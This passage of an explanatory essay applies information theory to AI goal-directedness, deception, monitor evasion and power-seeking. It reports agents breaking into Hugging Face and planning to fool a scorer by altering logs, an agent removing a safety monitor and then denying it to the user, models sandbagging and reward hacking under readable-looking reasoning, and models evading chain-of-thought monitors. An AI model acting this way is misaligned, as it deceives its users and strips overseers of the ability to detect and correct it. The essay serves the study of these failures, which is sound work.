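The method also worked when fine-tuning mixed the special documents with up to twice as much ordinary text, which weakens their trace. At every mixture, it found more relevant tokens than an earlier method that compares the models' internal activations. An AI investigator that saw the token list described the purpose of the fine-tuning more accurately. In models with deliberately added biases, a single pass found tokens related to about a third of the biases.

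That is useful to an auditor who doesn't know where to look, but it identifies only a topic, not a goal. A list full of cake words fits a model that promotes cakes, one that warns against them and one that was merely trained on a lot of text about them. The list also picks up accidents of the training data, such as the capital letters. The method found no trace of about two thirds of the biases, even though it had access to the full probabilities of both models.

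### Performance relative to ability

Other tests do without code length. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, point out that a system may do badly at a task because it lacks the ability rather than because it isn't trying. They define

goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) / (best performance its abilities allow − random performance)

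In one of their tasks, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but the measurements are noisy. To estimate its ability, the researchers first ask it only to measure single blocks, then simulate how tall its towers would be if it measured as carefully during the full task. If random towers averaged 15 cm, the simulated towers 18 cm, and the model's actual towers 17 cm, the model would score two thirds.

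Most models scored below 1. They typically took fewer measurements when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task, and encouraging prompts helped only somewhat. The scores are weak evidence about current agents because the study tested models from early 2025 or before and excluded reasoning models, which often made up the environment's replies. A low score might also reflect a limited ability to combine skills. Everitt and colleagues report that the shortfall differs from the general decline in performance over long contexts, but that rules out only one explanation based on ability.

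This measure shows how fully the model pursues a goal that the researchers gave it, which is different from what MEG measures. It can't be used to find a goal that nobody suspected.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also examines the model's internal states. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B had to move through grid mazes to a goal square. It chose the best move less often in larger and denser mazes, but rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference, which suggests that it was responding to the task rather than to quirks of the layout.

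When the model needed a key to open a door, it succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its mistaken moves went towards the key. "Its goal is to reach the goal square" is therefore a good but incomplete summary of the model's behaviour. Adding "and it tends to move towards keys" lengthens the description by a few bits but probably saves more in encoding the model's moves.

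The researchers also trained small classifiers on the model's activations. The classifiers recovered a rough map of the maze, including the positions of the model and the goal. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map, so a move that looks pointless on the real grid can be sensible given the model's map.

Arghal and colleagues estimated the model's uncertainty about its moves by running it repeatedly and counting how often it made each one. They did not use the model's own probabilities because, by the end of its written reasoning, the chosen move had a probability close to 1. This matters for applying code length to such agents, because an action takes almost no bits to encode once the reasoning is given.

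### Is it all in the eye of the beholder?

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. Several of its objections use variations on the mouse example. In one, the grid has no cheese, so wandering at random is as good a strategy as any, and the mouse can't be told apart from one that is looking for cheese. MEG gives the mouse a score of zero, but Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the maximum in this case, so every behaviour counts as equally goal-directed.

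This objection seems weak if we read the score as an amount of evidence. Zero bits then means that the situation couldn't have revealed whether the mouse wants cheese. MacDermott and colleagues likewise warn that a lack of evidence for a goal is not evidence that the goal is absent.

A more serious objection concerns how finely to describe a goal. The mouse may want cheese, this particular piece of cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and the same walk across the grid fits all three. Code length offers a partial answer. Suppose "this piece of cheese" takes 5 more bits to state than "cheese". As long as both goals predict the same behaviour, the odds favour the shorter one by 32 to 1. Suppose the piece is then swapped for another and the mouse loses interest. If the probability of that was 97% under the narrower goal and 3% under the broader one, the odds become about even. A second test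 with the same result favours the narrower goal by about 32 to 1.

So experiments can separate goals that are tied on a passive record. The initial 5 bits still depend on the language the observer uses to state goals, and a short record may never outweigh that choice. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call their own definition of agency relative. This doesn't make the answer arbitrary, because an observer who fixes the language and the list of goals in advance can still predict new behaviour badly.

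Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that the measures fail when agents respond to one another. If two mice compete for the same cheese, each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, and the computation needed to find it grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. An observer could treat the other mouse's recorded behaviour as part of the environment, which makes the calculation feasible but leaves out bluffing and anticipation. This limitation matters for systems in which hundreds of agents work together.

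### Inferring the motives of real agents

OpenAI's agents did work together in that way in July 2026, when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test that required them to exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used a message board they were not supposed to have, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

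METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. The strongest evidence is that within hours of setting up the board, they had already worked out how to generate the flag for any task. Many were also very confident that their own task was impossible, so they had little use for a legitimate solution.

The agents carried on because they thought a flag alone would not be enough. They had concluded from a paper about the test that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag they hadn't obtained through the intended flaw. Many of the messages on the board before the attack were therefore about ways to fool the scorer, such as swapping the target program for an easier one or altering the logs. The agents hoped that other runs stored at Hugging Face would reveal how the scorer worked. METR supports this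 account with more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' raw reasoning.

Once an agent has the flags, the two motives predict different behaviour. If an agent that wanted only the answers had a 5% chance of continuing, and one that wanted to understand the scorer had a 90% chance, then continuing would take about 4 fewer bits to encode under the second motive, which would be evidence for it. These numbers are only illustrative. The evidence from 700 agents would not be 700 times as strong, because their decisions were far from independent: the agents copied and recruited one another.

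A single motive also doesn't explain all of the agents' behaviour. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempt but would give the others information, which "it wants to pass its own test" predicts badly. This was partly because recruiters picked agents with little to lose, such as those that had already seen the flag and expected the scorer to disqualify them. But METR also found that agents who recognised that the attack was out of scope and unethical still joined it, partly from a general inclination to help their peers.

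The agents were wrong about the scorer. According to METR, OpenAI had not switched on any check of how an agent obtained its flag, so the flags the agents generated would have passed. Most of their effort would seem pointless to anyone who judged their goal by how the test actually worked. It makes sense only given what the agents believed, which investigators could learn much more easily from their written reasoning than from their actions. A measure such as MEG, which calculates the best actions from the real environment, would miss the agents' goal unless the observer included their mistaken belief in the model.

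In its investigation, METR had to leave much of the analysis to AI systems that it says are often unreliable, and its data was missing a small part of the agents' activity. It also couldn't query the main model, so it couldn't test how that model behaved in a new situation, as one could with the mouse by replacing the cheese. The agreed scope didn't include whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR thinks a full investigation should cover that question and, according to The Decoder, acknowledges that such an investigation could take weeks or months.

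## Can information theory say anything about deception?

Information theory limits how much a monitor can learn from text about a hidden intention. But it can't identify a lie from the text alone, because a lie and an honest statement can be the same sentence with the same code length. The limit is loose, since a yes-or-no intention amounts to at most one bit and a few words can reveal it. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its model GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, but it based this on how often monitors were right, which is not a measure of information.

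### What deception involves

A system deceives a person when it internally represents a claim as false but leads the person to believe it through what it says or omits.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) describes a case where this matters. An Astra agent and its subagent removed a safety monitor during a coding task, and Astra reported the work as done without mentioning it. When the user asked directly, Astra denied having removed the monitor. Several readings of such a case are possible:

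| The agent represents | The agent says | The user believes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor removed | "I removed it" | Monitor removed | Honest report |
| Monitor still running | "I didn't remove it" | Monitor still running | Honest mistake |
| Monitor removed | "I didn't remove it" | Monitor still running | Deception by a false statement |
| Monitor removed | "The work is done" | Monitor still running | Deception by omission |
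| Monitor removed | "I didn't remove it" | Monitor removed | Failed lie |

An honest mistake and a successful lie can use the same words and leave the listener with the same false belief, differing only in what the agent represents. Both agents had interpreted their instructions as permission to remove the monitor, which suggests that Astra did represent the removal. However, OpenAI says it does not yet have a satisfying explanation of the behaviour.

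Researchers disagree about what counts as deception. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) requires the model to deliberately try to create or maintain a belief it considers false. *AI Deception* (2025) leaves out intention and counts a signal as deceptive if it systematically causes false beliefs that change the receiver's actions in the signaller's favour. This definition is easier to test, but it could count an honest error as deception if the error reliably benefits the signaller. *Truth and Deception* (2026), an economic model, separates whether a message is literally false from whether it produces false beliefs, so a literally true message can still deceive.

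What the system represents is the hardest part to observe. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a language model's apparent beliefs change easily with context, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role.

### A lie can have the shorter code

Log-loss has no term for what the writer represented or what a reader came to believe. Suppose a base model has learned from conversations in which people who broke something denied it 60% of the time. If the model matches those proportions, the lie takes 0.74 bits to encode and the truth takes 1.32.

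Mutual information has a similar gap. Suppose a system answers a yes-or-no question, and each answer is equally likely to be the one it internally represents as true. Its words carry 1 bit about what it represents whether it always gives that answer or always gives the opposite one. A system that always gives the opposite answer deceives only listeners who take it at its word, so a measure of deception has to include the listener.

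*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) models a naive listener who assumes that each statement is true with probability 1 − ε. If ε is 0.1 and the listener starts undecided, a false statement lowers the probability they assign to the truth from 50% to 10%. Encoding the truth then takes the listener 3.32 bits instead of 1, an increase of 2.32 bits. An honest mistake would cause the same increase. An observer who knows the truth and the listener's beliefs can therefore measure how badly a message misled the listener, but must also know what the speaker represented internally to call it deception.

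### The limit on monitors that read text

The *data-processing inequality* states that processing data can't add information about where the data came from. If an intention influences a text, and a monitor reaches its verdict from that text alone, then

I(intention; verdict) ≤ I(intention; text)

The limit holds for any human or machine monitor, however capable. If the monitor also reads tool calls or a model's activations, those count as part of the data, and the limit rises.

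An evaluator who sees only a system's behaviour may learn nothing about whether it is deceptive. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) proves that if a system can reproduce a less capable agent's behaviour exactly, such an evaluator can't tell the two apart. This also holds when the behaviour differs only in ways the evaluator doesn't notice. The same reasoning applies to a deceptive system that behaves just as an honest one would until it gets an opportunity.

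*The Compliance Gap* (2026) applies the inequality to AI systems that promise to follow instructions about how to do a task but don't. Nine people classified 29 matched pairs of sessions from the text alone. Their kappa was 0.13, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. In preliminary data, six language models averaged 40% to 53% correct on the same pairs, while guessing would get about 33%. Automatic checks of the tool-call logs were at least 95% accurate.

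This is good evidence for checking the logs, but it doesn't show where the limit is. The language models seem to have done better than the people with the same text, so missing information can't fully explain the people's poor results. A better reader might also outperform the models.

### An intention worth 0.08 bits

In practice, the inequality rarely rules out detection. If there is a 1% chance that a system has some harmful intention, the entropy of that yes-or-no question is

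0.01 × log2(1/0.01) + 0.99 × log2(1/0.99) ≈ 0.08 bits

A monitor that answered the question perfectly would gain only 0.08 bits on average. A reply of 500 tokens at 1 bit per token contains 500 bits, more than 6,000 times as much. The text could therefore contain enough information to reveal the intention, but the inequality provides no evidence about whether it does.

The figure is small because it is an average. Learning that the intention is present provides 6.6 bits, but 99 times out of 100 the monitor only confirms that it is absent, which provides about 0.01 bits. A monitor that catches 90% of harmful intentions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless systems provides about 0.05 bits on average, or 63% of the maximum, even though more than half of its alarms are false.

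The inequality can't be used to determine how much of the text depends on the intention, which is the useful thing to know. Experiments can partly measure this, as in Amram's comparison of a base model's likelihoods under different hidden prompts.

### Mutual information in a chain of thought

A *chain of thought* is the reasoning that a model writes before its final output. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, ask how much a monitor gains from reading it. They write X for the prompt, Z for the chain of thought, O for the output, and Y for some property of the output, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. An ideal monitor that reads the prompt and the reasoning is more accurate than one that reads only the prompt by at most

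√(2 × I(Y; Z | X))

with the information in nats. This limit can be very loose too. If 1% of outputs cheat regardless of the prompt, the information is at most 0.056 nats, and the formula allows a gain of 33 percentage points. But a monitor that never raises an alarm is already right 99% of the time, so the real gain can't exceed one point.

Anwar and colleagues also split the information that the reasoning carries about the output:

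I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X)

Only the first term on the right helps the monitor. A chain of thought might reveal which variable names a program will use without revealing whether the program cheats. Monitoring therefore requires reasoning that is informative about the output, but that alone is not enough.

Real monitors fall short of the ideal for two reasons. The *information gap* is the monitor's error in predicting the output from the reasoning, and the *elicitation error* is its error in judging the output. Both are KL divergences. A model that monitors itself has no information gap, but it may still misjudge the output it predicts.

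The researchers tested this by training small Qwen models on tasks on which they could cheat. In one, any negative answer to a mathematics problem earned full reward. In another, a translation of a theorem into the formal language Lean only had to pass a syntax check, so a meaningless statement could pass. On both tasks, the monitor's accuracy fell sharply even when training rewarded only task performance. The models wrote reasoning that looked genuine and then cheated in their output.

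Rewarding the models for satisfying the monitor made this worse, there and on a programming task. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) had already reported that penalising "bad thoughts" makes models hide their intent but does not stop most of the misbehaviour.

Anwar and colleagues' remedy is an extra reward based on code length. For each attempt, they calculate

log P(output | its own reasoning) − log of the average P(output | reasoning from each of 16 attempts)

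and divide by the output's length. Suppose an output has a probability of 50% given its own reasoning and 2% given the reasoning from each of the other 15 attempts. The average is 5%, so its own reasoning saves 3.3 bits. The saving can't exceed 4 bits before the division, because the attempt's own reasoning is one of the 16.

With this reward, the monitor stayed accurate and the models cheated less, although cheating persisted on the Lean task. A judge model also rated how completely the reasoning covered the steps to the answer:

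| Coverage, from 0 to 4 | Programming | Mathematics | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 0.81 | 2.13 | 0.98 |
| Task and monitor rewards | 1.67 | 3.27 | 0.97 |
| Task, monitor and information rewards | 2.60 | 3.33 | 2.47 |

However, coverage is a doubtful guide to honesty. On programming and mathematics, it rose when the researchers added the monitor reward, even though the monitor became less accurate. Mutual information was also unreliable. During training with the monitor reward, its rank correlation with monitor accuracy was 0.93 on programming and 0.87 on mathematics, but −0.10 on Lean.

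A model might also raise the information reward by copying its answer into its reasoning. When the researchers told GPT-OSS-120B that the evaluator rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable, the share of reasoning chains that included the answer at least twice rose from 3.8% to 55.1%. But they found little explicit gaming, and the estimated information changed only slightly.

A more basic limitation for deception is that the theory assumes the property of interest depends only on the prompt and the output, which isn't true of a hidden intention. An honest and a deceptive system can produce the same output for different reasons. Their reasoning could reveal that difference without affecting the output, so the necessary condition no longer applies. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis may not cover properties of the model itself.

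### Information that a monitor can't use

Mutual information counts everything in a text that depends on an intention, even if no realistic reader could extract it. A long encrypted email still contains nearly all the information in the original, but it is useless to someone without the key. High mutual information is therefore necessary for successful monitoring but not sufficient.

*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) addresses this question using *usable information*, which depends on what a particular reader can do with a text. Steganography is hiding a message in innocent-looking text. The paper's *steganographic gap* reflects how much readers differ in their ability to use the same text. In controlled experiments, the gap varied with the strength of the encoding and the capability of the monitor.

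Usable information doesn't obey the data-processing inequality. Decrypting an email, for example, adds no information but makes its contents usable. A more capable monitor can therefore extract more usable information from the same text, up to the limit set by mutual information.

### Do deceptive policies have short descriptions?

If an honest policy and a deceptive one behave identically in training, they earn the same reward, so the data can't favour either. Which one emerges depends on the training process's other biases. One argument is that these biases favour deception, because many deceptive policies would do well in training.

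Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher, set out a version of this argument in a 2023 report on *schemers*, AI systems that pursue power while pretending to be aligned. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) summarises the argument as saying that schemers can have many different goals but a non-schemer's motives must be benign, so there are more possible schemers and training seems more likely to produce one. *Counting arguments in AI safety* notes that such reasoning works only if there is no strong reason to expect the rarer outcome. A plain count gives every goal equal weight, so it uses no measure of simplicity.

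Evan Hubinger's version relies on description length, the number of bits needed to specify the policy in the network's weights. He and his colleagues raised the same worry about conditioned predictors, that an agent with a simple goal might take fewer bits to specify than the right kind of helpfulness.

Belrose and Pope object that counting possibilities is a poor way to predict what training produces. Far more functions fit a set of training data and fail on new data than fit both, so by similar reasoning we would expect neural networks always to overfit, yet in practice they often generalise well. On this view, predictions should depend on how readily real training finds a policy, which may not correspond to either the number of goals or the length of the shortest program.

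Some people concede that weighting all goals equally is unrealistic, but reply that the variety of goals compatible with scheming is still weak evidence for it. Another reply is that the comparison with overfitting benefits from hindsight, because researchers had already found methods that generalise, whereas nobody knows which methods avoid scheming.

Another approach is to count programs instead of goals. Among all 100-bit strings, one in 1,024 begins with a given 10-bit program, and about one in a million begins with a given 20-bit program. A program of n bits therefore gets a weight of 2^−n, the same starting weight as in Solomonoff's theory. This removes the assumption that all goals are equally likely, but the answer depends on program lengths that nobody can calculate.

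Suppose an honest policy takes 60 bits to specify, and there are a million deceptive policies of 70 bits each. The odds favour the deceptive policies, taken together, by nearly 1,000 to 1. But if each deceptive policy also needs 30 bits of instructions for recognising when to behave well, the odds become about a million to one in favour of honesty.

Those instructions might take few extra bits to describe if the base model has already learned to represent deceptive characters, but it has also learned to represent honest ones. Deciding when to deceive also uses some of the network's limited computation, which description length doesn't measure. The argument is a reason not to infer honesty from good behaviour in training, but it doesn't give a usable probability of deception.

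### How OpenAI measured Astra's monitorability

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) stated that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the tests. Astra performed a task, and a monitor based on GPT-5.6 Sol answered a question about what Astra had done. The monitor saw only Astra's chain of thought, only its actions and outputs, or both. The question was whether a hint had influenced Astra's answer, which steps Astra had taken, or whether its output had some property, such as exploiting a flaw in a test.

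The score, called g-mean², depends on how often the monitor catches what it should and how often it correctly raises no alarm. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) defines it as

true positive rate × true negative rate

A monitor with a true positive rate of 90% and a true negative rate of 99% scores 0.89, the product of the two rates. This score isn't an information-theoretic measure. A monitor that flips a coin scores 0.25, although its verdicts carry no information. One that is always wrong scores 0, although reversing its verdicts would make them perfect. The score also doesn't depend on how common the behaviour is, whereas the verdicts of the first monitor provide about 0.05 bits of information per case if 1% of cases involve the behaviour and 0.72 bits if half do.

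*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) points out another problem with the questions about hints. Whether a hint caused an answer depends on what the model would have done without it, which the data generally can't show. If a model gives the hinted answer 40% of the time without the hint and 70% with it, the hint could have caused the answer in anywhere from 30% to 60% of cases.

Astra scored lower than Sol at most lengths of reasoning when the monitor read only the chain of thought, and usually when it read everything. Astra scored higher when the monitor read only actions. OpenAI attributes most of the decline to shorter chains of thought, some of them empty, which leave little to read. On one set of coding tasks, however, the main cause was the monitor's threshold for treating reasoning as suspicious, so a lower score doesn't always mean that the text contained less information.

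OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also tested abilities that could help a model evade monitoring:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Follows instructions about the style or content of its reasoning (OpenAI, 750 to 1,250 tokens) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Follows such instructions (UK AISI) | 48% | 93% |
| Length of mathematics problem solved half the time without written reasoning (UK AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
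| Deliberately wrong answers caught from the reasoning, when told to evade detection (OpenAI) | Nearly 100% | Under 11% |

UK AISI cautions that Astra may have seen some of the mathematics problems in training. It also didn't test whether Astra evades monitors, and the abilities it did test are imperfect substitutes for testing this directly. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) found that the relationship between control over reasoning and monitorability varied by task across 12 models.

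A monitor may have little information for detecting deliberately wrong answers. Both models' accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9% when they were told to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge. An observer who knew the honest accuracy would gain about 0.11 bits of evidence per question, enough to turn a 1% suspicion into even odds after about 58 independent questions. But an evaluator gives the test to find out the honest accuracy. To someone who doesn't already know it, the answers look like those of a less capable model that is trying its best.

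Astra could also become harder to monitor without being told to evade monitoring. In one test, OpenAI told it to attack a decoy system. A monitor that read only Astra's reasoning caught every successful attack, but it caught substantially fewer when OpenAI mentioned the monitor to Astra. A monitor that also saw Astra's actions still caught them all.

OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning in ordinary text. When Astra had to solve difficult mathematics problems secretly during a coding task, a monitor with full access always detected this. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on LessWrong, calls OpenAI's confidence in this finding unjustified. The tests don't rule out an encoding that the monitors missed.

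Reward training doesn't seem to affect monitorability in a consistent direction. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes earlier research in which RLVR reduced models' control over their chains of thought more than tenfold. Astra's control, however, increased during reinforcement learning. OpenAI is still investigating the cause, but it is fairly confident that it didn't directly reward particular kinds of reasoning and that architecture changes weren't responsible.

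Most of the evidence of evasion comes from tests that instructed Astra to evade, and OpenAI reports that Astra respects security and safety restrictions more often than Sol. But the trend has continued with the later GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI found better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests, according to a passage thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

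## Can information theory measure power-seeking?

Information theory can measure how much influence an agent has, but that measurement alone can't show whether the agent is seeking influence. An agent may have a lot of influence because someone gave it a powerful account, because its task requires one, or because it sought access it didn't need. In the most direct attempt to measure the influence of language model agents, successful logins scored high, but the task required the agent to log in.

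### Influence in bits

*Empowerment* is the most information that an agent's actions can carry about later states. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in 2005 as the capacity of a channel whose input is the agent's actions and whose output is what its sensors later detect:

empowerment = maximum of I(actions; later state) over all ways of choosing actions

Suppose an agent has four actions that lead to four distinguishable states. If it chooses each action equally often, the resulting state reveals which one it took, so its empowerment is 2 bits. If all four actions lead to the same state, its empowerment is 0. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives the general rule that perfect control over N distinguishable outcomes provides log2 N bits of empowerment. Unreliable actions provide less. If an agent has two actions and each has the other's effect 10% of the time,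 its empowerment is 0.53 bits instead of 1. The agent must also be able to perceive the difference between outcomes, so *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the subject, describes empowerment as a combination of control and observation.

The mutual information between an agent's actions and their results depends on how often it takes each action. Empowerment is the channel capacity, the maximum of this quantity over all possible policies, so it measures what the agent could do rather than what it usually does. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) gives the example of an agent with 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last leads to another. If the agent chooses at random, its actions carry only 0.08 bits of information about the resulting state. If it takes the last action half the time, they carry 1 bit, which is the maximum and therefore its empowerment.

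### Power as average achievable value

Empowerment doesn't refer to goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, instead define the power of a state as an agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

POWER = (1 − γ)/γ × average over reward functions of (best achievable value − reward of the current state)

Here γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent values later rewards. The subtraction removes the reward for the agent's current state, and the factor in front keeps the total finite.

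Suppose an agent can move to any of n states and stay there, and each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. POWER is then the average of the best of n draws, n/(n + 1):

| States to choose from | Empowerment | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 bits | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 bit | 0.67 |
| 4 | 2 bits | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 10 bits | 0.999 |

Going from 4 options to 1,000 adds 8 bits of empowerment but only 0.2 to POWER, because the best of four is usually fairly good already. The two measures can also rank states differently. Turner and colleagues give an example of two states with equal empowerment at every time horizon, but only one lets the agent choose an intermediate state and a final state independently. That state has higher POWER for most reward functions.

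Their theorems rely on symmetry. Suppose two actions lead to separate parts of an environment, each reachable only through that action. Suppose also that swapping some states' labels turns the options after the first action into a subset of the options after the second. Then every reward function that favours the first action has a counterpart, with the same rewards swapped between states, that favours the second. So across all rearrangements of any reward function, the second action, which keeps more options open, is optimal at least as often as the first.

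A similar argument applies to shutdown for agents that maximise long-run average reward. If shutdown is one permanent state and the agent could settle in any of three others, shutdown is the best choice only one time in four when the states' rewards are independent and random.

However, seeking power is not always optimal. In another of Turner and colleagues' examples, a longer route can lead to three end states and a shorter route to only two of them. The longer route has more POWER (0.75 compared with 0.67), but it is optimal only if the third end state is the best, which happens a third of the time.

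### Are trained goals like random ones?

The theorems assume optimal policies and count all rearrangements of a reward function equally, and neither assumption describes a language model well. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that learned policies are rarely optimal and that designers try to choose good rewards.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that an agent acts on its own values, not on rearrangements of them. If it values shutdown at 3 and no other state above 2, it will shut down, even if most rearrangements of those numbers would make it avoid shutdown. Counting the rearrangements is informative only if training could easily have produced them.

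He also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has enough states, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there. Either agents would go there, which would make the problem easy to fix, or the number of states is a poor predictor of what agents will do. The second seems more likely, because an agent would probably value all the sheep-counting states about equally. If so, the argument about shutdown is weaker too. The result depends on how one weights the possible goals, as it does in the counting arguments about schemers.

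Later work relaxes both assumptions. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the results to policies close to optimal, and *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) cites an extension to a broader class of suboptimal policies. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) consider only goals consistent with the rewards an agent received in training. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that an agent with such a goal is likely to avoid shutdown when given the choice in a new situation. This is a better model of training, but calling the outcome "likely" still requires weighting the goals that remain.

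Even if power would help with most of an agent's goals, the agent may not pursue it. Thorstad points out that money is useful for many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank because he also cares about other people and the law. A model trained on human writing may have similar competing values. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that the theory predicts behaviour better when agents have a chance of absolute or near-absolute power, which few people ever have.

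### Estimating empowerment from transcripts

These theorems don't measure any particular agent. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, do this with a method called EELMA, which works on records of what an agent read and did. It estimates *effective empowerment*, the mutual information under the agent's own policy:

average of log2 [P(later state | current state, action) / P(later state | current state)]

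This is the number of bits saved in encoding a later state by knowing the action. If a web page has a 10% chance of appearing later, but a 40% chance given the link the agent clicked, knowing the click saves 2 bits. The later state is a random number of steps ahead, with nearer steps more likely.

Many sentences can describe the same state, so counting how often each state follows each action doesn't work well with text. EELMA instead converts each observation and action into a short list of numbers that reflects its meaning. It then trains networks to pick out the real later observation from a batch that also contains observations from other trajectories. The networks do this both with and without the agent's action, and the difference between the two matching scores estimates the number of bits saved. The estimator doesn't take the agent's goals or rewards as input, although the researchers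 give agents many different goals to vary their behavior.

Song and colleagues checked the method on two text games where they could also calculate empowerment directly: moving around a grid with boxes, and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The rank correlation between estimated and calculated values was 0.80 to 0.94. In the grid, an agent shut in by immovable boxes had almost no empowerment, and one that could push the boxes had the most. When the researchers removed the instruction to reason step by step before acting, effective empowerment fell from 0.19 bits to 0.01 in the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 in the puzzle.

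The method's robustness to wording is less certain. In the main results, EELMA's typical error stayed low when a language model rephrased the observations, at 0.05 bits in the grid and 0.13 bits in the puzzle. But the appendix gives an average estimate of 0.025 bits for the rephrased puzzle, where the true value is 0.295. The puzzle figures are hard to reconcile, because this average is 0.27 bits too low, about twice the reported typical error.

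### Does empowerment track performance?

Song and colleagues then tested GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B on WebArena, a set of tasks on copies of real websites. On three of the four sites, the rank correlation between empowerment and reward ranged from 0.83 to 0.94. On the fourth, a shopping site, the two had no clear relationship, perhaps because the tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on navigating the site.

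The high correlations are weak evidence because they come from only four models. Across all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation was 0.39. If the combinations were independent, a correlation at least that strong in either direction would occur by chance about one time in seven. Empowerment still did better than simpler measures, such as the variety of states visited. The correlations for those measures ranged from −0.38 to 0.16.

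The results also depend on how one measures performance. The reward counts quick successes more than slow ones, and on the copy of Reddit this changes the ranking:

| Reddit tasks | Tasks completed | Reward | Effective empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.7% | 0.015 | 0.42 bits |
| GPT-4o | 14.2% | 0.054 | 0.71 bits |
| o3 | 17.1% | 0.032 | 0.39 bits |

o3 completed more than three times as many tasks as GPT-4o-mini but had slightly lower empowerment.

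Qwen did badly on the same tasks, yet its empowerment was about as high as that of GPT-4o-mini and o3. In 43 of 106 attempts it left the test environment, most often for the real Reddit. Song and colleagues call this jailbreaking but attribute it to confusion between the test copy and the real site. The pages Qwen reached depended on its actions, so they raised its empowerment without helping with the task.

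Errors can have the same effect. In customer service tests set in a simulated shop, smaller Qwen models scored higher than larger ones because they made up invalid tool calls, which produced many different error messages. Each model completed only 3% to 7% of the tasks.

### The login

Song and colleagues tested whether empowerment could detect a gain in access by removing the automatic login from the shop's administration site. The agent had to find a username and password on another page and enter them. GPT-4o with a memory of one step did this in 137 of 182 attempts.

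Typing valid credentials scored an average of 0.27 bits, compared with −0.09 for invalid ones. The difference was clear for passwords but not statistically significant for usernames, which had only 22 invalid entries. The true value can't be negative, so the estimator was off by at least 0.09 bits on the invalid entries, a third of the score for valid ones.

Song and colleagues present this as a case study of power-seeking and suggest using the method to screen for highly empowered behaviour, though they say high empowerment doesn't necessarily mean an agent is power-seeking. Here the agent had to log in to do its job, and WebArena's standard prompt gives the address of the page with the passwords. The experiment therefore shows that the method can detect an important gain in access, but not whether the agent sought more access than it needed.

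Effective empowerment could also miss habitual power-seeking, because it compares an action with what the same agent usually does. Suppose an agent on some page takes an extra permission 1% of the time, and later states always reveal whether it did. Taking the permission then scores 6.6 bits. If the agent takes it 75% of the time, the score is 0.4 bits, and if it takes it every time, even an exact calculation gives 0. Channel capacity doesn't depend on the agent's habits, so it avoids this problem but can't show whether the agent habitually takes the permission.

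### Influence that serves no goal

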